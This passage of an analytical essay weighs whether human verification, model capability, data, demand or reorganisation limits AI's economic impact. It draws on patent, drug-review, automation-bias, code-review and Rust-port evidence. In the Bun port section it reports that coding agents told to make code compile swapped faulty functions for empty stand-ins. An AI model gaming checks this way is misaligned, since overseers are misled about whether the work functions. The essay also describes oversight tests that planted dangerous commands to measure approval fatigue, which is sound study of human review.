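At a success rate of 2.5%, a client would have to review an average of 40 projects to find an acceptable one. At 41.3%, the client would review two or three. At $100 per review, the cost of finding an acceptable project would have fallen from $4,000 to about $240, without any improvement in the reviewers. In October 2025 the models were the limit on this kind of work, because 39 out of 40 projects would have been failures even if checking had been free and perfect.

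About four out of every ten projects are now good, and the client gains a lot from knowing which four. Verification has become more valuable because the models improved. It should become less valuable again if success rates approach 100%, except where a rare error does great harm. Whether models or verification are the limit may therefore change from year to year.

Even the best agent fails on most of these projects, and checking its work doesn't fix the failures. Checking may also be harder for a firm than for the benchmark's judges, who can compare the agent's result with a professional's version of the same project. A firm that used an agent to avoid hiring a professional won't have that version.

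Executives answered the surveys within about three months of the benchmark's 2.5% result. Of the firms that had not invested, 42% called AI immature, which was a reasonable judgment at the time but may no longer hold.

### Costs, data, demand and reorganisation

The cost of fitting AI to a particular business is one limit on deployment that involves neither weak models nor a shortage of checking. Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI* gives the example of a bakery whose five bakers each earn $48,000 a year and spend about 6% of their time checking the quality of ingredients. A camera system that did this checking would save about $14,000 a year, far less than it would cost to build. The paper estimates that, across the United States, the tasks worth automating account for only 23% of the pay for tasks that computer vision could do.

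This calculation assumes the system is as accurate as the worker, so neither poor models nor verification explains the shortfall. The researchers estimated that sharing systems across a whole industry could raise the figure to as much as 88%. These numbers are now mainly of historical interest because they are based on 2022 wages and on vision systems that needed costly training for each use. A firm can give a language model a new job by writing instructions, and agents can do some of the work of adapting themselves to it. But small firms still have fewer workers over whom to spread the remaining cost.

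Poor access to data is a more current problem. Hinds and colleagues found that 53% of workers couldn't reach critical information through their firm's AI systems. In one of their examples, a model retrieves a company's third-quarter figures but has no record that the finance department restated them two weeks earlier. A more capable model might flag that the figures could have changed, but it couldn't confirm this without that record. A reviewer would catch the mistake only if they knew about the restatement. Workers at organisations that gave AI more of this context spent 9% less of their AI time on botsitting, a modest difference that favours the sponsor's product. In the survey by Baslandze and colleagues, only 11% of firms that had not invested in AI gave a lack of data as a reason.

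Weak demand is harder to observe. A consultancy that can write twice as many reports gains little if its clients don't want more. Baslandze and colleagues found that gains in revenue per worker were most closely associated with investing in AI to create better products or reach customers, and less closely with investing in it to cut costs. This fits the idea that firms gain when they can sell the extra output, but firms in growing markets may be more likely both to develop products and to raise revenue.

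Firms may also be slow to reorganise. If 40 employees each save an hour a week, the firm frees the equivalent of one full-time job, but it can use those hours only by moving work between people. Otherwise each employee just has a slightly easier week. In the Workday survey, nearly nine in ten organisations had updated fewer than half of their roles to include AI skills. This could be why 75% of the workers surveyed by Hinds and colleagues felt more productive while only 13% thought their organisation was performing significantly better. In *AI Isn't Breaking Work. It's Already Broken*, Newport blames that gap on how firms organised work before AI arrived. The productivity J-curve would also predict such a gap.

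Paul Leonardi, a researcher on *The Work AI Index*, told the Miami Herald that firms now expect ordinary employees to manage AI tools without allowing for the work this involves. On this view, a firm may have enough people to verify the output but has not reorganised their jobs to include checking it.

### How to tell the explanations apart

An experiment could separate some of these explanations. Suppose an insurer uses agents to draft decisions on claims. It randomly assigns some teams an old model that is right 40% of the time and others a new one that is right 80% of the time. Half the teams on each model also get twice the usual time for checking. For simplicity, assume that reviewers catch every error and that no draft goes out unread. The figures below show how many good decisions a team would complete each week.

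| What limits the team | Old model, usual checking | New model, usual checking | Old model, double checking | New model, double checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification: reviewers can check 50 drafts, and many more are waiting | 20 | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| The model: only 50 claims are suitable for agents, and reviewers can already check them all | 20 | 40 | 20 | 40 |
| Demand or organisation: the insurer can use only 20 decisions | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

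Even if verification is the limit, a more accurate model doubles the number of good decisions, because reviewers waste less time on bad drafts. If the new model were faster but no more accurate, it would lengthen the review queue, and a team limited by verification would still complete 20 decisions. A firm that gains from a new model may therefore still have been limited by verification. The extra checking time is more informative, because it helps teams on the old model only when drafts are waiting for review.

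Poor data would be easy to mistake for weak demand in this experiment. If the agents were wrong because they couldn't see customers' policies, the new model might also be right only 40% of the time. Teams that could already check all their drafts would then complete 20 decisions whatever the insurer changed, as they would if demand were weak. To tell the two apart, the insurer would need to give some teams' agents access to the policies. If reorganisation is slow, teams might also complete 20 decisions at first and more a year later, so a short trial would miss the increase.

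The trial wouldn't show whether the cost of customisation limits deployment, because every team in it already has a working agent. If cost is the limit, the insurer should equip more teams when agents become cheaper to set up, even if the agents' accuracy and the time for checking stay the same.

In practice, it is difficult to change the model without also changing verification. *Managing Verification Debt* (2026), a paper on the use of AI in research, notes that more capable models can help with verification. But they can also produce more interconnected material and take researchers into fields they know less well, where checking is harder. Reviewers may change too. Tate and Yang (2026) warn in *'Like drinking from a firehose'* that if expert reviewers resign, firms may replace them with junior staff who trust AI more and approve its work faster. A firm that did this would record more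 reviews while verifying less. The insurer would have to track errors found after release as well as the number of decisions.

Real studies come close to parts of this experiment. *The verification divide* describes a randomised trial that gave small-business owners in Kenya the same AI adviser. Revenue and profit rose by around 15% for owners who were already doing well and fell by roughly 10% for those who were struggling. Since the AI was the same, the difference must come from the owners or their businesses. The article attributes it to the owners' ability to catch the AI's errors. Struggling owners may plausibly have failed to recognise bad advice, but successful owners may also have had more money to act on good advice.

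*Making Generative AI Workable at Work* (2026), which covers small businesses in Kenya and Nigeria, also considers verification a more common limit than generation. It bases that view on earlier research and notes that people in these settings often work across several languages and depend on local knowledge. If a model lacks that knowledge, the problem could be classed as one of verification, data or the model itself.

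In education, *Verified, not generated* (2026) examined AI-generated study materials in a university course. Its results favoured having a named tutor check the materials before release over leaving students to check them. The improvement came from changing who did the checking, not from a better model. But students' learning is a different outcome from a firm's output, and tutors who know the subject may do more to improve materials than find errors.

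Yotzov and colleagues plan to repeat their survey twice a year, which may provide more evidence. If most executives still report no effect in 2027, after such large improvements on the Remote Labor Index, weak models will be a less convincing explanation. That result wouldn't show that verification is the limit, since slow reorganisation and weak demand would also lead to it.

### Which explanation fits which work

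Verification is probably not the main limit for firms that have barely started with AI. They have little output to check, and their executives mention immature technology and untrained staff as obstacles. Small firms also have less to gain from each tool they set up.

A year ago, almost no agents could complete freelance-style projects. Most attempts still fail, so model capability remains the larger limit, but verification now matters for the substantial minority that succeed. Access to data better explains the limit on everyday office work that depends on a firm's own records, where workers spend slightly more time supplying information than checking the results.

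In marketing and other creative work, people can often judge a draft quickly, and a poor one does little harm. *The Instrumental Dissolution of Typing* predicts a lighter verification burden in such work, and also in software, because automated tests do much of the checking. But Chen and Stratton found longer review times in software firms, which suggests that tests remove less of the burden than the paper implies. The argument is more convincing for creative work, where demand for more material is a likelier limit than verification.

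The case that verification is the limit should be strongest where errors are serious and only an expert can find them. Human resources is one candidate, since its staff handle decisions about people that have to be accurate and fair. In the Workday survey, HR staff made up 38% of the employees with the most AI-related rework, the largest share of any function, though that share partly depends on how many HR staff took part. IT workers were more likely to see a net benefit, often by using AI for exploratory analysis where imperfect output was acceptable.

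Baslandze and colleagues found the largest implied gains in finance, at about 0.8% in 2025, compared with roughly 0.4% in manufacturing and construction. This is harder for the theory to explain, because errors in finance are expensive and a shortage of verification should therefore hold gains down. Finance may have more work that AI can do, and its gains might have been larger with more checking. None of these studies varies the model and the checking separately in finance, law or human resources, so they can't show how much more those fields would gain from additional reviewers than from the next model.

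## How well do people verify when there is more to verify?

A limit based on human review is worth having only if reviewers find errors and keep finding them as their workload grows. The clearest evidence comes from patent examination, where researchers could observe how the same examiners worked when their employer cut the time allowed for each application.

### Patent examiners with less time

The US Patent Office allots examiners a set number of hours per application, and each promotion cuts the allotment by roughly 10 to 15%. In *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, Frakes and Wasserman followed about 9,000 examiners through more than a million applications decided between 2002 and 2012. They compared each examiner's decisions across grades, which removes lasting differences between strict and lenient examiners. Supervisors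 assign most applications at random within a field, so senior examiners don't generally receive better ones.

The hours below are for applications in artificial intelligence, while the grant rates cover all fields.

| Examiner's grade | Hours per application | Rise in grant rate since grade 7 | Rise after separating out years of experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 45.1 | – | – |
| 9 | 39.5 | 3.8 points | 2.6 points |
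| 11 | 35.1 | 7.7 points | 3.3 points |
| 12 | 31.6 | 11.5 points | 4.9 points |
| 13 | 27.5 | 14.8 points | 6.6 points |
| 13, with partial authority to sign | 25.3 | 16.8 points | 8.4 points |
| 14 | 23.4 | 18.6 points | 10.3 points |

The patent office granted 68% of applications overall. Assuming that less time can turn a rejection into a grant but never the reverse, halving examiners' time changed the outcome of 10 to 19 of every 100 applications. Frakes and Wasserman calculate that the office would issue 40,000 to 45,000 fewer patents a year if every examiner had as many hours per application as a grade 7 examiner.

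Examiners tend to err by granting patents because the law presumes that an application is valid, and they must grant it unless they can set out grounds for rejection. Rejections for obviousness take the most time, since the examiner must combine several earlier documents, and their share of all rejections fell by five points from grade 7 to grade 14. At the higher grades, examiners also contributed a smaller share of the earlier inventions cited in the patents they granted, which suggests that they searched less. Code review often has the same default, because a reviewer can approve a change with one click but has to explain a refusal.

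Frakes and Wasserman tested the quality of the extra patents by looking at 172,000 US patents whose owners had also applied in Europe and Japan, where examiners have more resources and apply similar standards. Both foreign offices allowed 44% of these inventions. The figure was seven percentage points lower for patents granted by examiners at grade 14 than for those granted at grade 7. Most of the grade 14 patents would have been granted at grade 7 too, so the extra ones were probably far below average.

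Senior examiners also work with less supervision, which could make them more lenient, but grant rates rose at the earlier promotions too, where the formal rules on supervision stay the same. Grant rates then fell gradually the longer an examiner stayed at one grade, perhaps because examiners were learning to write better rejections before the next promotion cut their time again.

*Empirical Essays in Innovation Economics* (Wilson-deGrazia, 2019), a thesis written largely at the Patent Office, partly challenges the time-pressure explanation. One chapter, written with two co-authors, concludes that learning explains most of the rise in approvals at an examiner's first decision, without any loss of quality. But the chapter covers only approvals at that stage, and it still finds a difference in quality between junior examiners and those at grade 14. So the effect of time pressure is probably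 real and closer to 10 points than to 19.

### Drugs approved just before a deadline

The evidence on drug safety is more disputed. Since 1992 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has collected fees from drug companies in return for deciding most applications by a deadline. In 2008 Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn reported that 14% of drugs approved shortly before the deadline later received the FDA's most severe warning or left the market for safety reasons, compared with 3% of other drugs.

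The FDA then found errors in the data. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives the corrected figures as 15% of 88 drugs and 5% of 226. Carpenter admitted omitting four or five severe warnings and said the FDA's records had also missed several. The corrected figures amount to about 13 drugs in one group and 11 in the other, so a few mistakes can change the percentages considerably.

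Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2011), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, studied a longer period with more measures of harm and again found more safety problems among drugs approved just before the deadline. They suspected that the deadline did the most harm to the last stage of review, when the agency settles a drug's label and how to manage its risks. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, in *Time Enough for Safety*, replied that the data still contained clear errors. After correcting them and accounting for other plausible explanations, they found no robust or statistically significant effect. Nardinelli was an FDA economist, so neither side was neutral.

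Reviewers may take longest over drugs whose safety is already in doubt, so drugs approved close to a deadline could cause more harm even if the reviews weren't rushed. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2021) partly avoids this problem by using dates unrelated to the drug. Approvals around the world surge in December, at the ends of months and before major national holidays, and the drugs approved then have more adverse effects, including deaths. The link is strongest for the drugs that regulators rushed most. This makes it more likely that rushing reviews causes harm, but the patent study is still much better evidence of how having less time affects reviewers.

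### How many of an AI's errors people catch

Firms rely heavily on people to check agents. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed agent systems, 74% of which depended mainly on human evaluation.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask for permission by default before it ran a command or changed a file. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of these requests. A careful user would also approve 97% if only 3% of the commands were bad, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared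 after 50 or more requests.

The testers had less to lose than people working on their own code, so real users may do better. Anthropic was also arguing for replacing these requests with an automatic check. And testers who saw the command late may have differed from those who saw it early, for example by clicking through requests faster. Even so, 13.6% is very low for such an obvious danger. Outside the experiment, many people had stopped checking altogether, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission requests turned off. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the problem "approval fatigue".

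Users rejected Claude's plans much more often, 39% of the time. Plans come up less often than commands, and people can judge whether a plan is what they want without reading any code. Some users must have rejected a plan because they changed their minds, not because they caught an error.

People who try harder still miss many errors. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos after researchers had deliberately made some of the ratings wrong. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and objected to 10% of the correct ratings. At those rates, reviewers checking 1,000 outputs from an AI that is wrong 20% of the time would catch 88 errors and raise 80 false alarms, so about half of their objections would be right. If the AI were wrong only 1% of the time, they would catch four or five errors and raise 99 false alarms. About 96% of their objections would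 then be wrong, and reviewers who noticed this would have a good reason to stop objecting.

Sometimes people check the wrong thing. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) observed 36 people overseeing a coding agent whose work contained silent defects, which produce no visible failure. The participants ran tests and inspected outputs, but they didn't produce the evidence that would have exposed the defects, and they sometimes misread the evidence they had. Their confidence was about the same on every task, although the share of defects they found varied widely, so a manager would have learned almost nothing about the quality of their review by asking how sure they were.

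Even with a complete record of an agent's work, people can miss its errors. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues found in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) that people reading an agent's step-by-step log missed small errors with large consequences. Academic peer reviewers have also missed errors that a short search would have exposed. Naito cites an estimate that about one in twenty papers accepted at two leading computer science conferences in 2025 contained at least two references that an AI had probably invented.

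### Trust and expertise

In Huang and colleagues' model, workers check less as an AI becomes more accurate. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a paper on measuring the time that AI saves, calculates how much less, assuming that each further minute of checking finds a fixed share of the remaining errors. Suppose ten minutes of checking halves the chance of an error, and a worker stops when that chance reaches 1%. The worker needs 30 minutes, or three halvings, if the AI is wrong 8% of the time, but only 20 minutes if a better model is wrong 4% of the time. The final work has the same 1% chance of error in both cases, so the whole benefit of the better model is the time saved.

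A worker who trusts the AI too much stops checking too early. If the true error rate is 8% but the worker believes it is 2%, the worker stops after ten minutes and leaves an error rate of 4%. The firm's records would show that this worker saved 20 minutes compared with a well-informed colleague, but they would not show the errors, so a firm that judges AI by time saved will favour the people who check least. The model is theoretical, and its neat result depends on the assumption about how checking finds errors. But under the other assumptions tested in the paper, too much trust still made work faster and worse in nearly every case.

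People form that trust quickly. In *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026), 63 people briefly tried an AI system that helps with literature reviews. Afterwards, 22 of them rated their trust in its summaries, with no further human checking, as high or very high. Those with more trust also expected to save more time, though none of them had finished a review with it.

Automation bias is the habit of accepting a machine's suggestion despite contrary evidence. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes the best-known recent experiment on it, in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a rating that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten ratings were correct, to build trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. When the rating was wrong, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to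 46% among very experienced ones.

Expertise therefore helped a lot, but the most experienced readers still went wrong on more than half of the misleading cases. The fall may be smaller in practice, because readers would need to see a real product handle more than ten cases before trusting it, and it would probably be wrong less often than three times in ten. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a randomised simulation with 20 radiology residents, also found that training protects people against wrongly following the AI, with an odds ratio of 0.09. If half of the less-trained residents' decisions wrongly followed the AI, about 8% of the more-trained residents' would. With so few residents, the true effect could be much weaker.

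*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, reports that people defer to an AI more as its output gets harder to check independently. Review is then weakest on the work that most needs it. The paper also reports that having the AI explain its answer doesn't reliably help and can increase trust in wrong answers.

### How people review agents' pull requests

Outside experiments, public code repositories show what reviewers do from day to day. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by AI agents in popular projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. About 61% had no recorded review, 23% had reviews only from other agents, and 16% had some human involvement.

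Projects that use agents heavily may review everything lightly, so Duma and colleagues also compared agents' and people's pull requests within the same projects. There the difference almost disappeared. People took part in reviewing 30.1% of agents' pull requests and 30.8% of those written by people, with unreviewed pull requests included in both totals. These figures are minimums because they miss reviewers who read the code and approved it without commenting.

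People commented differently on pull requests by agents than on those by people. On agents' pull requests, 26% of human comments were instructions to an agent, such as telling it to fix a failed test, compared with under 2% on people's. The remaining human review comments work out to about 43 for every 100 pull requests by agents and 74 for every 100 by people. These counts still include remarks such as "thanks", and Duma and colleagues didn't adjust for the size or difficulty of the changes. But a firm that counted only whether a person had taken part would see no difference between the two groups.

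Other evidence suggests that reviewers are wary of agents' code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review on AI-generated code. Most of the 239 practitioners surveyed for *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) said they initially trusted AI-authored pull requests less, but they described much the same checks as for human ones. People can also be wary of AI work without being better at telling whether it is right. Naito cites experiments in which people rated a text as less accurate when it had an AI label, whether or not it was true.

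### Where the next reviewers come from

If experience makes people better at catching errors, firms need a supply of experienced people. Catalini and colleagues fear that AI will shrink that supply by taking over the junior work through which people become experts. The patent data support part of this argument, that people improve by doing the work, since examiners who stayed at one grade made more use of the difficult obviousness rejections over time.

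Some evidence suggests that firms are hiring fewer beginners. Using American payroll records, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found in 2025 that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed ones since late 2022. Older workers in the same occupations saw no such fall. The comparison controls for shocks that hit a whole firm, but higher interest rates and earlier over-hiring in technology may still have hurt beginners most. Humlum and Vestergaard, however, found no noticeable effect of chatbots on pay or hours in Danish records.

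Even a real fall in junior hiring would take years to reduce the number of experienced reviewers. Suppose a firm has 100 experienced reviewers, ten leave each year, and ten juniors complete five years of training to replace them. If the firm cuts its junior intake by 13%, the number of reviewers stays the same for five years. Five years after that, it has fallen to about 95. The firm that He and colleagues studied tripled its volume of code in little over a year, so for now growth in output strains review far more than a shortage of trainees does.

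Skilled reviewers can lose their skill quickly when they rely on AI. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish clinics, comparing the colonoscopies they performed without AI before and after the clinics introduced it for other patients. The share of procedures in which the doctors found a precancerous growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study was observational, and changes in patients or workload could explain some of the fall. But if the finding is right, a reviewer who relies on AI for routine cases may within months become less able to check it.

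AI can also speed up learning. In a study of customer-support staff at one company, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond found that workers with two months' experience and an AI assistant performed as well as those with more than six months and no assistant. The workers kept some of the gain when the assistant was temporarily unavailable, so they had learned something. But doing a task well and catching someone else's error are different skills. *Large language models in emergency medicine education* describes how structured help from a language model can immediately improve trainee doctors' diagnoses, while its convenience may leave them generating fewer ideas of their own.

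No study here follows juniors who learned with AI until they become reviewers, so the long-term claim is plausible but untested. Checking the agents' output is a doubtful substitute for the work juniors have lost, at least without close supervision, because inexperienced people are most easily misled by that output.

### Review that works and review in name only

Reviewers need enough time for each item, as the patent study shows, but extra time would have done little to help the testers who approved a dangerous command they could have read in seconds. A firm can also free up reviewers' time by better selecting which items they see. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a test of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. People had to review 39% of one system's work and 30% of the other's to reach the same 76% reliability. A firm therefore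 could not have planned its review staff from accuracy alone.

Reviewers also need information that doesn't come from the AI they are checking. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people judged AI answers, 70% of which were correct, using the source document, selected passages from it, or support written by a language model. Those with the AI-written support trusted the AI that produced the answers considerably more and accepted more of its answers. An agent's summary of its own work can likewise repeat a mistake in more persuasive words. *Counting the Bandages* makes the untested prediction that giving reviewers sources, tests and a clear view of what has changed would reduce both the errors they miss and the total time they spend, while a more accurate model would mainly save time.

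Feedback on misses is harder to arrange, because reviewers usually don't hear about an error they let through until it does damage. The Patent Office rechecks a sample of each examiner's decisions, and other organisations could do the same or plant errors for reviewers to find. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes tracking whether a reviewer disagrees with an agent less often over time. Less disagreement could mean that the reviewer is tired or that the agent has improved, and a firm can tell which only if it knows how many errors there were.

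Finally, reviewers must be able to refuse work without being penalized. Carpenter and colleagues note that an agency that misses a deadline faces a quick and certain penalty, while the consequences of a bad approval are uncertain and come years later. A reviewer whose team has a target for finished work is in the same position. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* therefore recommends that nobody who benefits from an approval should give it. Naito uses researcher Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails but never had real control over it. Reviewers who must sign off on more than they can read, and who can't slow the flow of work, fit that description.

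## How much verification can be automated?

A limit based on human reading time would be far too strict if machines could do most of the checking. The ten engineers in the opening example could review 200 outputs in their 100 hours a week. If automated checks could settle 90% of outputs, the engineers would read only the rest and could handle 2,000 outputs in the same time. At 99%, they could handle 20,000.

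Anthropic's *Migrating our Messages API to Rust* (2026) describes a "generator–verifier gap": checking a solution is often much easier than finding one. For example, anyone can check a completed Sudoku in a minute, however long it took to solve. But Anthropic also reports that its Claude models now work on live systems where code is harder to verify than to write.

How much a passed check establishes depends on its type. The table ranks five types from strongest to weakest. The ranking assumes a firm does each one well, because ten carelessly written tests would establish less than a good AI review.

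| Type of check | What a pass establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | The program meets its specification for every input | Whether the specification is right |
| Complete test suite | The program gives the expected result in every tested case | Untested cases and wrong expectations |
| Comparison with an older system | Old and new systems match on the inputs compared | Other inputs and faults in the old system |
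| AI reviewer | A model looked for faults and reported none | Faults that the model doesn't recognise |
| AI judge with a written standard | A model rated the output as meeting the standard | Whether the rating and the standard are right |

### Formal proof

A formal proof shows that a program meets its specification, a precise mathematical statement of what the program must do. Someone writes the proof in a language such as Lean, and a small program called a proof checker confirms that each step follows from earlier ones. The firm has to trust the checker but not the writer, so an AI agent can write the proof.

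A proof covers only what is in the specification. Suppose a bank proves that its transfer program never changes the total amount of money across all accounts. A program that sends every payment to the wrong customer also has that property. The proof checker can't detect that the specification should also mention the recipient, so someone has to notice the omission.

Compilers, which translate source code into instructions a computer can run, provide good evidence of what proof achieves. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, used randomly generated programs to find more than 325 previously unknown bugs in compilers. One compiler, CompCert, came with a proof that covered most of its code. The researchers found bugs in a part the proof didn't cover, and others that arose because the formal description of the processor left out a limit on the size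 of a number. In the proved core, they found none of the errors they had found in the other compilers.

AI can make proofs easier to write, and Anthropic lists formalising mathematical proofs among the tasks Claude can take on. If a proof shows that a program meets its specification, people might need to read only the specification, which can be much shorter than the program. But much of what firms produce, such as a letter to a customer or a plan for a new market, has no mathematical specification.

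### Test suites

A test runs a program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. In *Agentic Verification*, Osmani (2026) recommends giving agents several kinds of test so that they can find and fix their own mistakes before a person reviews the work. End-to-end tests simulate a user's actions, such as adding an item to a basket and paying for it. In property tests, a tool generates thousands of inputs to try to break a rule that must always hold, such as an account balance never falling below zero.

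Testing thousands of inputs can still miss a rare fault. If a fault appears on one input in a million, 10,000 random inputs have only about a 1% chance of exposing it. A firm that handles a million orders a month would expect to see it about once a month.

Tests can also repeat their author's mistakes. An agent that wrongly applies a discount after tax will probably write a test that checks for the same wrong result. Osmani prefers end-to-end tests partly because an agent has more trouble passing them with a feature that doesn't work. Even with those tests, someone still has to decide whether the discount applies before or after tax.

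### Comparison with an older system

When a firm replaces a program, it can feed the same inputs to the old and new versions and investigate every difference in their output. Willison (2026) quotes a developer who used AI agents to translate part of a JavaScript engine, about 25,000 lines, from C++ to Rust, another programming language, in two weeks. The developer required the two versions' output to match byte for byte and reported that the translation broke nothing that had worked before.

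Anthropic used this method for its Messages API, which customers' software and Anthropic's own apps use to reach Claude. Claude wrote a first Rust version of the core in about a week. Teams of Claude agents then looked for differences from the existing Python version and fixed them.

A comparison like this doesn't require anyone to write down everything the system should do. That is useful for live systems, where, as Anthropic points out, users often rely on quirks that no test covers. But it also carries over old mistakes, so if the old system rounds some invoices incorrectly, a perfect copy will too. A firm building something new has no older system to compare it with.

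### The Bun port

Bun, a toolkit for running JavaScript programs, gets more than 22 million downloads a month. In May 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, used a pre-release Claude model to translate its code from Zig to Rust, a language whose compiler rejects many kinds of memory error. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) reports that the agents translated 535,496 lines in 11 days, with about 64 working at once at the peak. The work cost around $165,000 at list prices, and Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed a year. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and sells Claude, but his account is open about mistakes.

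The main check was Bun's existing test suite, which was written in TypeScript rather than Zig and so also worked for the Rust version. On one Linux system, the suite included about 60,600 tests and 1.39 million individual checks. Two separate Claude sessions also reviewed each change. They saw the changed code but not the reasoning behind it, and Sumner had told them to assume the code was wrong. They caught faults that the compiler had accepted, including one that would have made Bun free the same memory twice.

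The agents didn't always pass checks in the way Sumner intended. When told to make the code compile, some replaced faulty functions with empty stand-ins, so the code compiled but didn't work. Sumner, who was monitoring the agents, changed their instructions, and the problem stopped within a few hours.

A failed test could also mean that the new version was better. One test gave Bun a file with 25,000 levels of nesting and expected an error. The Rust version used less memory and read the file, so it failed the test. In a comment on Hacker News, Sumner, posting as Jarred, wrote that such tests now use 200,000 levels. Sumner also wrote that the port deleted or skipped no existing tests, but added five new skipped tests for known bugs that earlier tests had missed.

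Sumner merged the port when every test passed on all six platforms. By 8 July the team knew of 19 regressions and had fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. For example, Rust removes one kind of internal check from the version users receive. One of these checks contained an instruction Bun needed, so a feature worked for developers but broke for users. An agent had also left a temporary value in the code, which cut the number of long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000, a limit some real projects exceeded.

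Neither the tests nor the AI reviewers caught any of the 19 regressions. That is still a small number for about 780,000 lines of Rust, and Sumner reports that the new version fixes 128 bugs in the old one. More regressions may have surfaced later, because most users had not yet switched. But Claude Code had been running on the Rust version since June, and Willison (2026) found evidence of this in a personal copy of the program.

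The first stable release, announced in *Bun 1.4* (Jarred, Ciro and colleagues, 2026), came on 20 August, 98 days after the merge. The team also added features and fixed thousands of older issues for that release, so the 98 days were not spent only on checking. *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good* (Piirainen), a critique by a frustrated user, lists missed release dates and more than 5,000 open pull requests. It quotes Sumner as saying that most of Bun's pull requests now come from "Claude prompting Claude". Some of the open requests may never have been worth merging, but such a long queue suggests that automated checks had not removed the need for people to decide what to accept.

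The port is good evidence against a limit based only on reading time. It added about a million lines, which would take one person 2,500 hours to read at 400 lines an hour. Sumner read a lot of the code and checked that the reviewers were catching errors, but could not have read it all in 11 days. A firm without a test suite like Bun's would have had far less reason to trust the result.

### The GitHub port

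GitHub rebuilt the software that runs its Copilot agent in more than 800,000 lines of Rust. Stephen Toub, who led the work, argues in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (2026) that nobody could have afforded such a rewrite before agents. *Making the migration affordable* (Downie, 2026) quotes his estimate that the rewrite would have taken a whole team a year or two. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) lists similar projects at Shopify, X and Discord.

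GitHub went more slowly than Bun and replaced its old Copilot runtime piece by piece. According to InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026), the work took about 14.5 weeks and 128 pull requests, and GitHub kept releasing new versions throughout. Automated tests and human reviewers checked the changes. Replacing one piece at a time makes it easier to trace a new fault to the change that caused it.

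The human reviewers can't have read everything closely. If all the new code came through those pull requests, they averaged more than 6,000 lines each. The median pull request at the firm that He and colleagues studied was 61 lines. Jovanović (2026) notes in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* that no human read all 800,000 lines. Teammates did review the work, and GitHub made the fastest way of running the new software optional, so an undetected fault there could affect fewer users.

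### AI reviewers

An AI reviewer reads a code change and comments on possible faults, much as a colleague would. It needs no specification or older system to check the code against, so a firm can use it on almost any code. Firms have adopted such reviewers quickly. At the firm that He and colleagues followed, AI reviewed 84% of pull requests by April 2026.

*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison of AI agents with human reviewers. It covers 278,790 review conversations in 300 open-source projects between 2022 and November 2025. Developers adopted 16.6% of the code suggestions made by AI agents and 56.5% of those made by people. The agents' adopted suggestions also made the code longer and more complex.

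A low adoption rate reduces the time an AI reviewer saves. If a developer spends two minutes considering each suggestion, each adopted suggestion takes about 12 minutes of developer time at the agents' adoption rate and three and a half at the human rate. But adoption doesn't measure whether a suggestion was right. Developers may ignore a correct comment about style, or fix a fault in a way the researchers' matching method missed. The agents are also at least a year old, and Bun's reviewers used a newer model.

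In code review, more than 95% of the agents' comments pointed out defects or suggested improvements to the code. Human reviewers also asked why the author had made a choice, discussed testing and explained how the project worked. When an agent started a review, the review ended after the agent's first comment 85% to 87% of the time. An agent may therefore find a coding error without settling whether the project needed the change.

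*From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury and Ferdous, 2026) found that developers merged 45.2% of the 281 pull requests written by AI agents that had comments only from review bots, compared with 68.4% of the 1,176 that had comments only from people. They abandoned 35% of the first group and 22% of the second.

The lower merge rate doesn't show that the bots reviewed badly. A good reviewer should sometimes stop a change, so it could even be a sign of quality. More likely, people comment on changes they care about, and a pull request that only bots comment on may have been going to be abandoned anyway. The researchers also found that in 60% of the abandoned pull requests, fewer than a third of the bots' comments mentioned a serious problem. But they didn't measure this for merged pull requests, where the bots' comments might have been just as poor.

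Neither study measures the share of real defects that AI reviewers find. To measure it, researchers would need code with known defects, perhaps ones they had planted.

### Correlated errors

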